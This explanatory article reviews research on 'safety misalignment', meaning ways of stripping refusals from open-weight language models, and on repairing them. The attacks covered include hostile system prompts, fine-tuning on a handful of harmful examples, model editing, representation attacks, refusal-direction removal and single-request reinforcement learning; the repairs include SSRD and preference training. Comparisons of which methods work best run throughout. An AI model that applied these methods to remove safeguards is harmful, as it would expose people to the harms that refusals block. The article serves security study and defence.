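# "Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models": how the refusals of open-weight models are removed, and what restores them

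## What did the study set out to measure, and how?

Safety alignment is the training that makes a large language model refuse harmful requests. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the public internet, which includes harmful material. Developers then train the model further, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to requests, including refusals of harmful ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

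Neither method deletes anything the model has learned, so a model that refuses to explain credit-card fraud still has whatever it picked up about fraud from the corpus. An attacker only has to remove the refusals, and doesn't need the data and computing power it would take to teach the model the subject.

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues set out to measure how easily an open-weight model loses its refusals and whether anyone can restore them. They presented the paper in February 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a computer-security conference in San Diego. Five of the six authors work at Tsinghua University, and the sixth, Xinlei He, works at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou. They call removing the refusals "safety misalignment". This is narrower than the usual sense of "misalignment"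 in AI safety because it does not imply that the model has goals of its own.

Safety misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a harmful request, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or an unusual encoding. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the user has to craft the trick again for each request. Safety misalignment changes the model's parameters or its system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before every user's message), after which the model answers harmful questions that are asked directly.

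Jailbreaking a model and removing its refusals may also differ in the quality of the answers they produce. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had already trained the refusals out of it. The jailbreaks that worked best on other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, even though it had no refusals to overcome. A model without refusals doesn't need jailbreaks, so it avoids this loss of quality, provided that removing the refusals did not damage it. A study of misalignment therefore has to measure the model's remaining capabilities as well as its willingness to answer harmful requests.

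Earlier researchers had removed refusals in several ways, but each group used its own data and its own yardstick, so nobody could rank the methods. Gong and colleagues put them through one test and asked four questions:

- Are models with different kinds of safety training all vulnerable?
- Which attack is the strongest?
- What makes an attack succeed?
- Which defence works, with open weights and with closed ones?

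The study tried to remove refusals by changing the system prompt, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful examples, and by model editing, which alters selected weights to replace particular stored answers. It also tested a new attack, SSRA, that needs no harmful answers to train on. The defenses it tested were data filters, "detoxification" before release, and a new repair method, SSRD.

### Who controls the weights

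A defender's options depend on who holds the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. In every case, the attacker wants a model that follows harmful instructions directly, keeps its abilities and costs little to make.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model ("open-source" in the paper) and run it privately. An attacker can then rewrite the system prompt, fine-tune the model by any method and edit any of its weights. The developer can intervene only before release, by filtering harmful text out of the training corpus or detoxifying the finished model. Filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs are little help, because someone who runs the model privately can leave them out. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, class such filters as system-level defences because they sit around the model and do not alter it.

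A closed model stays on its provider's servers. Users can send it questions and, if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, upload training examples. They cannot change the preset system prompt or choose the training algorithm, so SFT is the only one of the four attacks they can use, and only in a restricted form. The provider can screen the uploads, monitor the fine-tuned model and repair it if it has stopped refusing harmful requests. Gong and colleagues also consider honest customers, who can weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data and would be punished unfairly if the provider cut them off.

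All the models in the experiments have open weights. The authors used them to simulate closed models on their own hardware and chose their own training settings, which gave them more freedom than a customer of a commercial service has. Their results for closed models are therefore evidence about a plausible provider, but they did not test an actual one.

### Three models and their safety training

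The main experiments use three chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Gong and colleagues kept the size constant so that differences in safety training would be easier to see.

Llama-2-7B-chat, from Meta, had the most elaborate safety training. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's own account, the developers first fine-tuned the model on examples of safe answers to adversarial prompts, then ran RLHF with a reward model devoted to safety, and finished with context distillation. In this last step, the model answers prompts that begin with an instruction to be safe, then trains on those safer answers with the instruction removed, so that it learns to be cautious without being told.

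Beaver-7B-v1.0 comes from Peking University. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-trained model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. They asked human raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. Beaver's training maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit, using a penalty that grows when the answers turn harmful. The procedure ran for three rounds. Version 1.0 is the product of the first round, before the researchers began red-teaming (searching for prompts that break the model) in the second.

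Mistral-7B-Instruct had the least safety training. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, fine-tuned the original version on public instruction data and called it a "simple and preliminary demonstration". They recommended a system prompt for safety, and with it the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test. Gong and colleagues tested a later version, v0.2, and measured their baseline without a system prompt. This put Mistral at little disadvantage, because in their test the default prompt lowered the share of harmful answers by only about 7 percentage points.

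### The test

The study measured harmfulness by putting 50 questions to each model and counting the harmful answers. The questions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues, and cover topics that the major providers all prohibit, such as fraud, violence and hate speech. The HarmBench classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, judges whether each answer is harmful, given the question. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 50 answers that it flags. The models run without a system prompt except where noted in the paper.

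The study measured utility as a model's average accuracy, called ACC, on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and ARC Easy (elementary science). It used only a tenth of each benchmark to save computing time.

The baseline scores of the unmodified models differ widely. The table gives these scores and the results of two checks that Gong and colleagues ran on their own measurement. All figures are percentages.

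| Model | ASR: judge, 50 questions | ASR: human annotators, 50 questions | ASR: judge, full question set | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 68.5 |
| Beaver-7B-v1.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 |

Before any attack, Llama answered one in fifty of the harmful questions and Mistral answered most of them, so an attack on Mistral has far fewer refusals to remove.

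### One number for harm and ability

An attacker wants high ASR and high ACC together, so the authors combined the two in a "misalignment score", on the pattern of the Cobb–Douglas function that economists use to relate output to labour and capital:

score = ASR^0.3 × ACC^0.7

Because the score multiplies accuracy and harmfulness, a model scores badly if it answers everything but has lost its abilities, or if it is able but refuses. The exponents give accuracy more weight than harmfulness. They are default values, and the paper does not derive them.

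Before any attack, Llama has an ASR of 2.0 and an ACC of 68.5, so its score is 2.0^0.3 × 68.5^0.7, or about 1.231 × 19.27 = 23.7. After fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, its ASR averages 90.7 and its ACC 67.6, which raises the score to about 3.866 × 19.10 = 73.8. Nearly all of the rise comes from increased harmfulness, because accuracy hardly changed.

Mistral scores 70.9 before any attack, almost as much as Llama after a highly effective one, so only the change from a model's own baseline shows an attack's effect. The score also rises very unevenly with the number of harmful answers. Llama's initial 23.7 points come entirely from one harmful answer, while the 44 or so more that it gave after fine-tuning added about 50 points in total.

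The score can't distinguish between models with an ASR of 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the accuracy. In the paper's supplementary results, Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, starts with an ASR of 2.0, an ACC of 70.0 and a score of 24.1. One change of system prompt brings ASR to 0 and lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. A detoxification method also brings ASR to 0 but lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. The score falls by 24.1 in both cases, although the difference in accuracy would matter a lot to a developer choosing between them. ASR and ACC are more informative when read separately.

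### How precise is a rate from 50 questions?

With 50 questions, each answer moves ASR by 2 points. The usual standard error of a proportion p over n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which for p = 0.5 and n = 50 comes to 0.071, or about 7 points. A conventional 95% interval is roughly twice that in each direction. Souly and colleagues warn that even the 313 questions in their published set are too few for a definitive measure of a model's robustness. (The version that the NDSS authors used has 346.)

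The usual formula for error bars also fails near 0 or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it generally gives error bars that are too narrow on small tests, and that they shrink to nothing when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. They recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which still gives a reasonable range at these extremes. Applied to the baselines here, it puts Llama's true rate between about 0.4 and 10.5%, and Mistral's between about 50 and 76%. A model with no harmful answers in 50 could still have a true rate of up to about 7%, so a defence that brings ASR "to zero" is better described as bringing it to a low level.

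Gong and colleagues ran most attacks three times, and the ± figures in the paper's tables show how much the three resulting models differ. All three were tested on the same 50 questions, so these figures do not cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The baselines come from a single run. Sampling error is too small to explain the main result for Llama, a change from 2% to 91%, but a gap of five or ten points between two attacks is weak evidence that one of them is better.

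The classifier used as the judge rated 64% of Mistral's 50 answers harmful, while human annotators rated 76% harmful, a difference of six answers. Its average bias was close to zero, however, when Souly and colleagues compared it with human raters over 1,361 answers. On the full question set, the classifier's figure for Mistral rises to 78%, just outside the Wilson interval from the small set. Chance may explain some of that rise, and so may the choice of the 50 questions, which were balanced by category rather than drawn at random. The three models rank the same by ASR in all three measurements. But if Mistral's real baseline is nearer 77% than 64%, attacks could raise it by at most about 23 points, not 36, and the paper's figures for Mistral probably overstate what the attacks added.

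### Answering is not the same as helping

A high ASR shows that a model answers, but the test was not designed to measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm. Mazeika and colleagues designed their judge to count an attempt as a success even if the content is wrong, so that a model's willingness could be measured separately from its competence. In their example, the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, and code that does not work still counts.

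Souly and colleagues built a grader that scores a refusal as zero and any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. The NDSS study used their questions but not their grader.

The study's questions come from Souly and colleagues, who chose them so that a person with internet access could write a top-scoring answer to each within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish results safely. HarmBench includes harder requests, such as those that come with a specific document or personal profile to work from. A HarmBench researcher tried to satisfy 20 of these with ten minutes of searching each and failed on all of them. Gong and colleagues used only HarmBench's judge, so their results cannot show whether a model without refusals gives an attacker more than a search engine would. ACC is some evidence that the altered models still work, but its three benchmarks test only whether a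 model can pick the right answer, not whether it can write out a long, correct procedure.

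## Which attacks removed the refusals, and why did some work better?

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the refusals from every model that Gong and colleagues attacked. In their main experiments, a new system prompt worked only on Mistral, and model editing worked only on Llama.

### Changing the system prompt

Replacing the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and requires almost no resources. The study tested the developers' default prompts (Beaver has none) and three hostile prompts published by earlier researchers.

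None of the four system prompts weakened Llama's refusals. It answered one of the 50 harmful questions without a system prompt and none with any of the four, a negligible difference. Its accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks fell, however, by as much as 10.3 points under one hostile prompt. Beaver's ASR changed by about 5 points at most. Mistral was much more susceptible. One hostile prompt raised its ASR by 26 points, from 64% to 90%, and the other two raised it by 4.7 and 8.7 points.

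Fine-tuning raised Mistral's ASR only a few points above that, so an attacker who wants a harmful Mistral has little need to train it. Its developers had recommended a system prompt to make it safer, so it isn't surprising that a different prompt could make it less safe. Gong and colleagues also ran the attacks on three other models. The prompt attack raised the ASR of Llama-3-8B from 6% to about 17% and slightly lowered that of Llama-2-13B and Qwen-2-7B.

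### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. The attacker collects harmful requests I and answers R that comply with them, then trains the model to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(R | I),

where p(R | I) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. Lowering the loss therefore means making compliant answers likely where refusals used to be.

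The strongest results came from a set of 100 examples that the paper calls HS, in which people wrote the requests and a language model wrote the answers. Training on it with LoRA raised the ASR from 2% to 88% for Llama, from 40% to 86% for Beaver and from 64% to 92% for Mistral. Average accuracy changed by less than one point for each model, and it rose for Beaver and Mistral.

The gap between 86 and 92% is three answers out of 50, too few to rank the models. Llama's elaborate safety training had a large effect on the model Meta released, but that effect was no longer measurable after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the additional models to a similar range, taking Llama-2-13B from 2 to 89%, Llama-3-8B from 6 to 86% and Qwen-2-7B from 30 to 80%.

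The study compared seven fine-tuning algorithms, which differ in what they allow training to change. LoRA, for instance, freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices. A rank-2 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 4,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The table shows what each algorithm did to Llama with 100 HS examples and with ten. All figures except those in the second column are percentages or percentage points.

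| Algorithm | What it trains | Share of parameters | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 10 examples | Change in ACC, 100 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 100 | 87.3 | 43.3 | −1.1 / −3.7 |
| LoRA | Thin matrices that correct the weights | 0.49 | 88.0 | 90.7 | −0.3 / −0.9 |
| AdaLoRA | The same, with more capacity where it helps most | 0.093 | 88.0 | 90.7 | −0.3 / −0.5 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that scale activations up or down | 0.009 | 72.0 | 57.3 | −2.1 / −10.9 |
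| Prompt-tuning | Artificial tokens placed before the input | 0.001 | 46.7 | 14.7 | −2.1 / −6.8 |
| LLaMA-Adapter v1 | Extra vectors inside the network | 0.182 | 63.3 | 34.0 | −7.8 / −13.0 |
| LLaMA-Adapter v2 | Such vectors plus some existing parameters | 0.228 | 83.3 | 28.0 | −3.0 / −3.7 |

LoRA and AdaLoRA removed refusals most effectively, and the number of trainable parameters doesn't explain why. AdaLoRA matched full fine-tuning with about a thousandth of the parameters, and (IA)³ beat LLaMA-Adapter v1 with a twentieth as many. Where the changes are made in the network seems to matter more. On Mistral, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, since all seven added between 25 and 31 points with the same 100 examples.

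These attacks also take little computing time. Gong and colleagues put it at about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor for six of the seven algorithms, with ten examples each and scoring included.

When each training step changed the weights too much, even LoRA and AdaLoRA badly damaged Llama's accuracy. In some of these runs ASR fell to nearly zero, presumably because a broken model can't write a coherent harmful answer either. The figures in the table come from settings chosen separately for each model, algorithm and size of training set, so a careless attacker may do worse on the first try.

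### Which examples do the damage

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. With LoRA, ten HS examples raised Llama's ASR by 88.7 points, as much as the full set of 100 did. Ten examples from another set, SA, raised it by only 6 points, and all 100 raised it by 73.3, less than ten from HS.

Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to how harmful the requests are, which they measured by giving the requests to the unmodified models. Llama gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in SA and seven of the ten in the small SA set, but to 2% of those in HS and none in the small HS set. Training a model to answer requests it already answers can't do much to weaken its refusals.

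"Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models" tested this explanation with ten requests from each set that all three models had refused. On Llama, the new SA selection added 47.3 points, compared with 6 for the old one. This supports the explanation, although the three training runs varied widely (±22 points). But refusal can't fully explain the difference between the sets, because ten refused HS requests added 86.7 points. The gap was just as clear on Beaver, where the SA requests added 10.7 points and the HS requests added 43.3.

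Some of the remaining gap may come from the topics the test covers. Half of SA concerns five topics, such as legal opinions and financial advice, that don't appear among the 50 test questions. HS is mostly about illegal activity, hate speech and physical harm, which together make up about three in five of the test questions. Training on the test's topics gives an attack an advantage, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from that of the training data's harmfulness.

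The damage spreads well beyond the topics in the training data, though, so this advantage is not decisive. Ten examples on illegal activity raised Llama's ASR by 75.3 points overall and by 60.8 points on other topics. Ten examples of hate speech raised it by 68.4 points on other topics. The model can hardly have learned about those topics from ten answers about hate speech. More likely, it already had the knowledge, and refusal is one general behaviour that a few examples on any topic can switch off.

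The paper concludes that training sets with several topics work better than sets with one. That holds for Llama, where the mixed set of ten examples added 88.7 points and the single-topic sets added between 55 and 75. The advantage is less clear on other models. On Beaver, ten examples on illegal activity did exactly as well as the mixed set, and on Mistral, two of the three single-topic sets did slightly better than the mixed set.

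Larger sets helped mainly by working across a wider range of training settings and giving steadier accuracy. They also helped full fine-tuning, which reached only 43% on Llama with ten examples.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without harmful text. One training set contained ten harmless requests with harmless answers, along with a system prompt that demands obedience. Training on it raised Llama's attack success rate (ASR) by 37.3 points with LoRA and by 52.7 points with AdaLoRA. The same training made Beaver safer, so this attack is far less dependable than training on harmful text.

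Hostile system prompts also made fine-tuning more effective on Llama. The prompt that had worked on Mistral had no effect on Llama by itself. Training on the ten weak SA examples raised Llama's ASR by 6 points without the prompt, and by 83.3 points when the prompt was used both during and after training. On Mistral, adding the prompt mostly reduced the effect of fine-tuning.

### Model editing

Researchers developed model editing to correct individual facts, for instance when a country gets a new president. ROME and MEMIT, the two methods in the study, first locate the layers that store an association between a subject and a fact, then change their weights so that the same input produces a new output. ROME changes one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several so that it can handle many edits at once.

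Gong and colleagues treated refusals as if they were outdated facts. For up to 100 harmful requests, they used a model editor to try to replace the opening of the model's own response with the opening of a harmful answer. They then tested the models on other questions, so a high attack success rate (ASR) would mean that the edits had changed more than the answers they targeted.

On Llama, ROME worked better with more edit requests and left the model's performance intact, while MEMIT caused large swings in accuracy when given many requests. On Beaver and Mistral, neither method raised the attack success rate much, and both often lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that editing has limited effect across models and often damages them.

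The paper's supplementary results suggest that "unreliable" would describe editing better than "limited". Editing raised ASR by 62.7 points on Llama-2-13B, 48.7 on Llama-3-8B and 44.0 on Qwen-2-7B, to about 65%, 55% and 74%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points, and on Qwen it rose. So the attack worked on four of the six models, and on Qwen its ASR came within 6 points of fine-tuning's. The paper doesn't explain why editing failed on Beaver and Mistral. One possible reason for Beaver is that its editing settings were reused from Llama and may not have suited it.

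The NDSS paper did not test decoding-time manipulation, which changes how the model's output tokens are chosen without changing its weights. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that this can reverse safety alignment without any training. The method compares the aligned model's token probabilities with those of its pre-trained version, then shifts the choice of tokens in the opposite direction from alignment.

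### Newer models and preference training

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of fine-tuning methods on four newer models, with 390 training requests in 13 categories. Its test was much larger than the NDSS one, with 1,900 questions. Three automatic judges assessed the answers by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human labels in 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

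"Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models" tested four forms of adapter-based supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only a small set of added parameters: LoRA, AdaLoRA, (IA)³ and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. It also tested two forms of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers use preference training to make models safer, but an attacker can mark the harmful answer as preferred and the refusal as rejected.

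Of the two preference methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer with a term that rewards a high ratio of the preferred answer's odds to the rejected answer's odds. The odds of an answer with probability P are P/(1 − P). In an attack, ORPO therefore trains the model to imitate a harmful answer and penalises the refusal.

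The table gives the percentage of test questions that got an unsafe answer. It includes full-parameter SFT, which the researchers ran as an additional check.

| Model | Before | LoRA | DPO | ORPO | Full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 | 73.6 | 41.5 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 53.1 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.8 | 75.4 | 42.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 79.6 | 51.3 |

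As in the NDSS study, three of the four models differed widely in safety before the attacks but were close afterward. The three also became unsafe on the same topics, which depended more on the training data than on the model. LoRA had a large effect on all three with only 13 examples, one per category. The attacks were weaker on average when Zhang and colleagues switched to the SA set from the NDSS study, so that difference between training sets doesn't depend on the NDSS test questions.

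Google's Gemma 2 is the exception. None of the four adapter-based methods got it above 11%. Full-parameter SFT reached 51%, while DPO, which is pure preference training, reached only 23%. ORPO reached 80%, but it includes an SFT term. Zhang and colleagues' description of the model as resistant to SFT and vulnerable to preference training therefore needs qualifying. ORPO was the strongest method overall only because of its result on Gemma 2. On the other three models, LoRA did slightly better on average.

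To look for an explanation, the researchers examined Gemma 2 with the "logit lens", which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. On one harmful prompt, the later layers' activations translated into words of apology both in the original model and after LoRA training. They translated into hesitation after DPO and harmful content after ORPO. This fits the idea that DPO suppresses a refusal without putting anything in its place, though a single prompt can't establish it.

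DPO was generally better than ORPO for repairing the models. Training with DPO, with safe answers marked as preferred, brought an ORPO-attacked Llama 3.1 back to almost no unsafe answers but lowered its utility by nearly 9 points. It had no effect on the same model after a LoRA attack. Attempts to repair Gemma 2 when it was still mostly safe made it less safe. For example, after a LoRA attack that had barely worked, repair with ORPO raised its rate of unsafe answers by 33 points.

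### An edit aimed at refusal itself

ROME and MEMIT replace answers one request at a time, so they are poorly suited to removing a behaviour that covers thousands of possible requests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published a more direct edit, weight orthogonalisation. It compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find directions in which they differ, and picks the one whose removal best suppresses refusals. It then alters the weights so that no layer can add anything along that direction. The edit needs no training and no examples of harmful answers.

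*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared this edit with jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning in which the harmful training requests carry a jailbreak phrase. Judged on refusals alone, each method did better on three of the six models. The edit cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 9.9%, while jailbreak-tuning cut it to 24.9%. On a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length before answering, the edit cut the rate only from 81.2% to 70.6%, while jailbreak-tuning cut it to 34.8%.

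The methods differed much more in how they affected the rest of the model's behaviour. On average across seven benchmarks, the edit reduced helpfulness by 2.2% and jailbreak-tuning reduced it by 13.4%. Jailbreak-tuned models also made far more factual errors when summarising meetings. The edited models gave more help with simulated cyberattacks in all six comparisons, although three of the gaps were under one point. Further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions restored some of the edited models' refusals.

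This complicates the 2025 ranking, in which fine-tuning came first and editing last. An edit can compete with fine-tuning if it targets refusal in general. But the fine-tuning data in Halloran's study were 98% harmless passages from books and 2% harmful examples, a mixture that suits an attacker who has to get past a provider's checks. Training on it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HellaSwag and ARC Easy, two of the NDSS study's benchmarks, by about 9 to 11 points. In the NDSS study, LoRA training on 100 purely harmful examples lowered Llama's scores by 0.3 points on average. Much of the 13.4% probably comes from Halloran's training mixture, which an attacker with open weights doesn't need to use.

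The NDSS benchmarks may also have missed some damage, because Gong and colleagues did not test instruction-following. In Halloran's tests, that Llama model lost the most in this area, where its score fell from 79.9 to 30.9. Zhang and colleagues found that after LoRA training, Llama 3.1 did not follow the required answer format in more than a fifth of its responses on one benchmark.

A larger comparison suggests that fine-tuning can keep most of a model's abilities when the attacker chooses the settings well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. It searched for the best settings for each pair of attack and model, and accepted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its original score on a demanding knowledge test. Jailbreak-tuning, this time with purely harmful data, was typically the most severe attack. Within that limit,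 every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale of the StrongREJECT grader, which also rates the quality of an answer. Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning and the ninth disturbed the model's activations while it ran, so nobody has yet compared the refusal edit with well-tuned fine-tuning on equal terms.

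## Can refusals be removed, and restored, without example answers?

Supervised fine-tuning needs harmful answers to imitate, but Gong and colleagues also looked for an attack and a repair that need no example answers. Both methods work on the model's representations of requests. As the model reads a request, each layer turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers used the last token's vector in the final layer to represent the whole request. The model also computes its next word from this vector, so the vector directly affects how the answer begins.

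Harmful and harmless requests produce representations that fall into different groups. In their conference talk, Gong and colleagues called the groups "linearly separable", meaning that a flat boundary can divide them.

Harmful and harmless requests still produce distinguishable activations in a model that has stopped refusing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of six intact chat models, then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples and reapplied the classifier. A random harmful request still scored higher than a random harmless one between 75 and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and run. A classifier that only counted words reached about 84%, so vocabulary explains part of this. But the scores had shifted overall, and the original cut-off between the two groups often did little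 better than chance.

Lee and colleagues also tested three base models without safety training, which separated the requests almost as well as their aligned versions. A model apparently learns from its original training data to tell the two kinds of request apart. Safety training then teaches it to refuse one kind.

### Moving harmful requests among the harmless ones

The Self-Supervised Representation Attack (SSRA) first records the original model's representations of a set of harmless requests. Fine-tuning then moves the representations of harmful requests towards the recorded ones, so that the model treats a harmful request like an everyday question. It also keeps the representation of each harmless request close to its recorded value, to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

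The attack measures the distance from every harmful request to every harmless one, so it pulls all the harmful requests towards the middle of the harmless group. The results suggest that the model can still tell one harmful question from another despite this, since the judge assesses each answer together with its question. The model can probably still use the earlier words of the request, whose vectors the attack does not target directly.

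SSRA raised Llama's ASR from 2% to 78.7%. With a different measure of distance, ASR reached 83.3%, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 78.7% is the best of 24 results, each from a different combination of how many harmful and harmless requests were used. It was picked by its score on the test questions, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

On the three additional models, SSRA raised ASR from 2% to about 83% for Llama-2-13B, from 6% to 68% for Llama-3-8B, and from 30% to about 69% for Qwen-2-7B. No model lost more than 2 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning on harmful examples reached an ASR 7 to 18 points higher than SSRA on all three.

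Gong and colleagues also ran SSRA without the loss term that keeps the model's representations of harmless requests from shifting. The attack still removed refusals, but Llama and Beaver lost more accuracy than they did with the term.

SSRA adds little to the practical threat, because it requires the model's weights, and anyone who has them can use ordinary fine-tuning, which works better. It also still needs harmful requests, although another model can easily write these. The attack is more interesting as evidence about refusal, because it shows that moving a request's representation can be enough to change whether the model answers.

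### One request and a judge

A year later, researchers at Microsoft reduced the data requirement much further. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that developers normally use to improve their models. The model being attacked writes several answers to a harmful request, so nobody has to supply an example answer. A second language model scores the answers by how fully they comply, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

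Training on a single request, for an alarming piece of fake news, weakened refusals in 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The share of requests that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B complied with rose from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, a safety test with 44 categories of request. The increase covered many subjects unrelated to the training request, including violence and fraud. This fits the earlier finding that ten examples on one topic weaken refusals on others.

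The size of the effect depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the same GPT-OSS model went from 0 to only 46%. That was still well above the 18% the researchers measured for a version with its refusal direction removed, an edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the edited version scored slightly higher, at 98% compared with 94%.

To compare methods overall, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied each model's attack success rate by the share of its abilities it kept. On this measure, the refusal edit averaged 69% and the single-request attack 79%. Using a full set of requests raised the attack's average only slightly, to 81%.

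The attack also lowered Gemma-3-12B's ratings of how harmful requests were. For 100 requests from Sorry-Bench, the average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 on a scale from 0 to 9, and 93 of the individual ratings fell. The model produces these ratings as answers, so the drop doesn't prove that it had lost the ability to recognise harm. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, attacked models kept most of the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests after they had stopped refusing.

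### Putting the representations back

The Self-Supervised Representation Defense (SSRD) tries to undo an attack by returning harmful requests to where the original model placed them. It minimises the loss

L = (1/n) Σ d(eᵢ, oᵢ),

where n is the number of harmful requests, eᵢ is the fine-tuned model's representation of request i, oᵢ is the original model's representation of the same request, and d is the distance between them. By default, Gong and colleagues measured distance by adding up the absolute differences between the coordinates.

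This example uses two coordinates, although real representations have thousands. Suppose the original model places request A at (4, 1) and request B at (5, 2), and fine-tuning moves A to (1, 3) and B to (2, 2).

- Distance for A: |1 − 4| + |3 − 1| = 5
- Distance for B: |2 − 5| + |2 − 2| = 3
- Loss: (5 + 3)/2 = 4

If repair training moves A to (3, 2) and B to (4, 2), the distances fall to 2 and 1 and the loss to 1.5. A loss of zero would mean both requests were back where they started. The formula uses no example answers. Unlike the attack's formula, it also has no term for harmless requests, so it doesn't explicitly protect the model's other abilities.

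Good evidence supports the principle behind SSRD. Lee and colleagues ran an attacked model alongside its original and, as the attacked model answered, replaced its activations at one layer with the original's. This restored refusals when the layer was beyond a certain depth. The later layers could still produce a refusal when they received the right input, even though the attack had changed them.

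SSRD needs the original model, as a reference for where the requests belong, and the ability to retrain the fine-tuned one. A provider that sells fine-tuning has both, but the developer of an open-weight model can't retrain other people's copies. Honest users could run the repair themselves, since the original is public, but an attacker would skip it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, with no further training, but whoever holds the copy would still have to choose to apply the repair.

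### How well the repair worked

Gong and colleagues repaired models after four fine-tuning attacks, using 50 harmful requests each time. They compared this with ordinary SFT re-alignment, which trains the model on 1,000 requests with "safe" answers. The table gives ASR in per cent, with each model's original rate in brackets.

| Model | Attack | After attack | After SFT repair | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
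| Llama (2) | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 86 | 64 | 6 |
| | Full fine-tuning, 10 examples | 42 | 67 | 1 |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 86 | 66 | 26 |
| | LoRA, 10 examples | 90 | 64 | 0 |
| Beaver (40) | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| | Full fine-tuning, 10 examples | 84 | 62 | 23 |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 90 | 40 | 39 |
| | LoRA, 10 examples | 80 | 55 | 21 |
| Mistral (64) | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 96 | 77 | 85 |
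| | Full fine-tuning, 10 examples | 92 | 75 | 81 |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 92 | 78 | 83 |
| | LoRA, 10 examples | 80 | 77 | 81 |

SSRD worked best on Llama after the ten-example LoRA attack, where it cut ASR from 90% to 0%. After the 100-example LoRA attack, Llama's ASR was 26% with SSRD, 24 points above the original model's, and Llama's accuracy was 6 points below the original's. In the other three cases, Llama's accuracy ended 2 to 3 points below the original's. Beaver and Mistral lost almost no accuracy.

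SSRD twice made Beaver safer than it had been before the attack. The paper doesn't explain why. The target model had identified the 50 requests as harmful, and training on these clear cases may have strengthened Beaver's refusals in less clear ones too.

SSRD also worked on the additional models. It lowered the rate from 90% to about 5% for Llama-2-13B, from 86% to 6% for Llama-3-8B, and from 82% to about 27% for Qwen-2-7B. Each final rate is within 3 points of the model's original rate, and no model lost more than about a point of accuracy.

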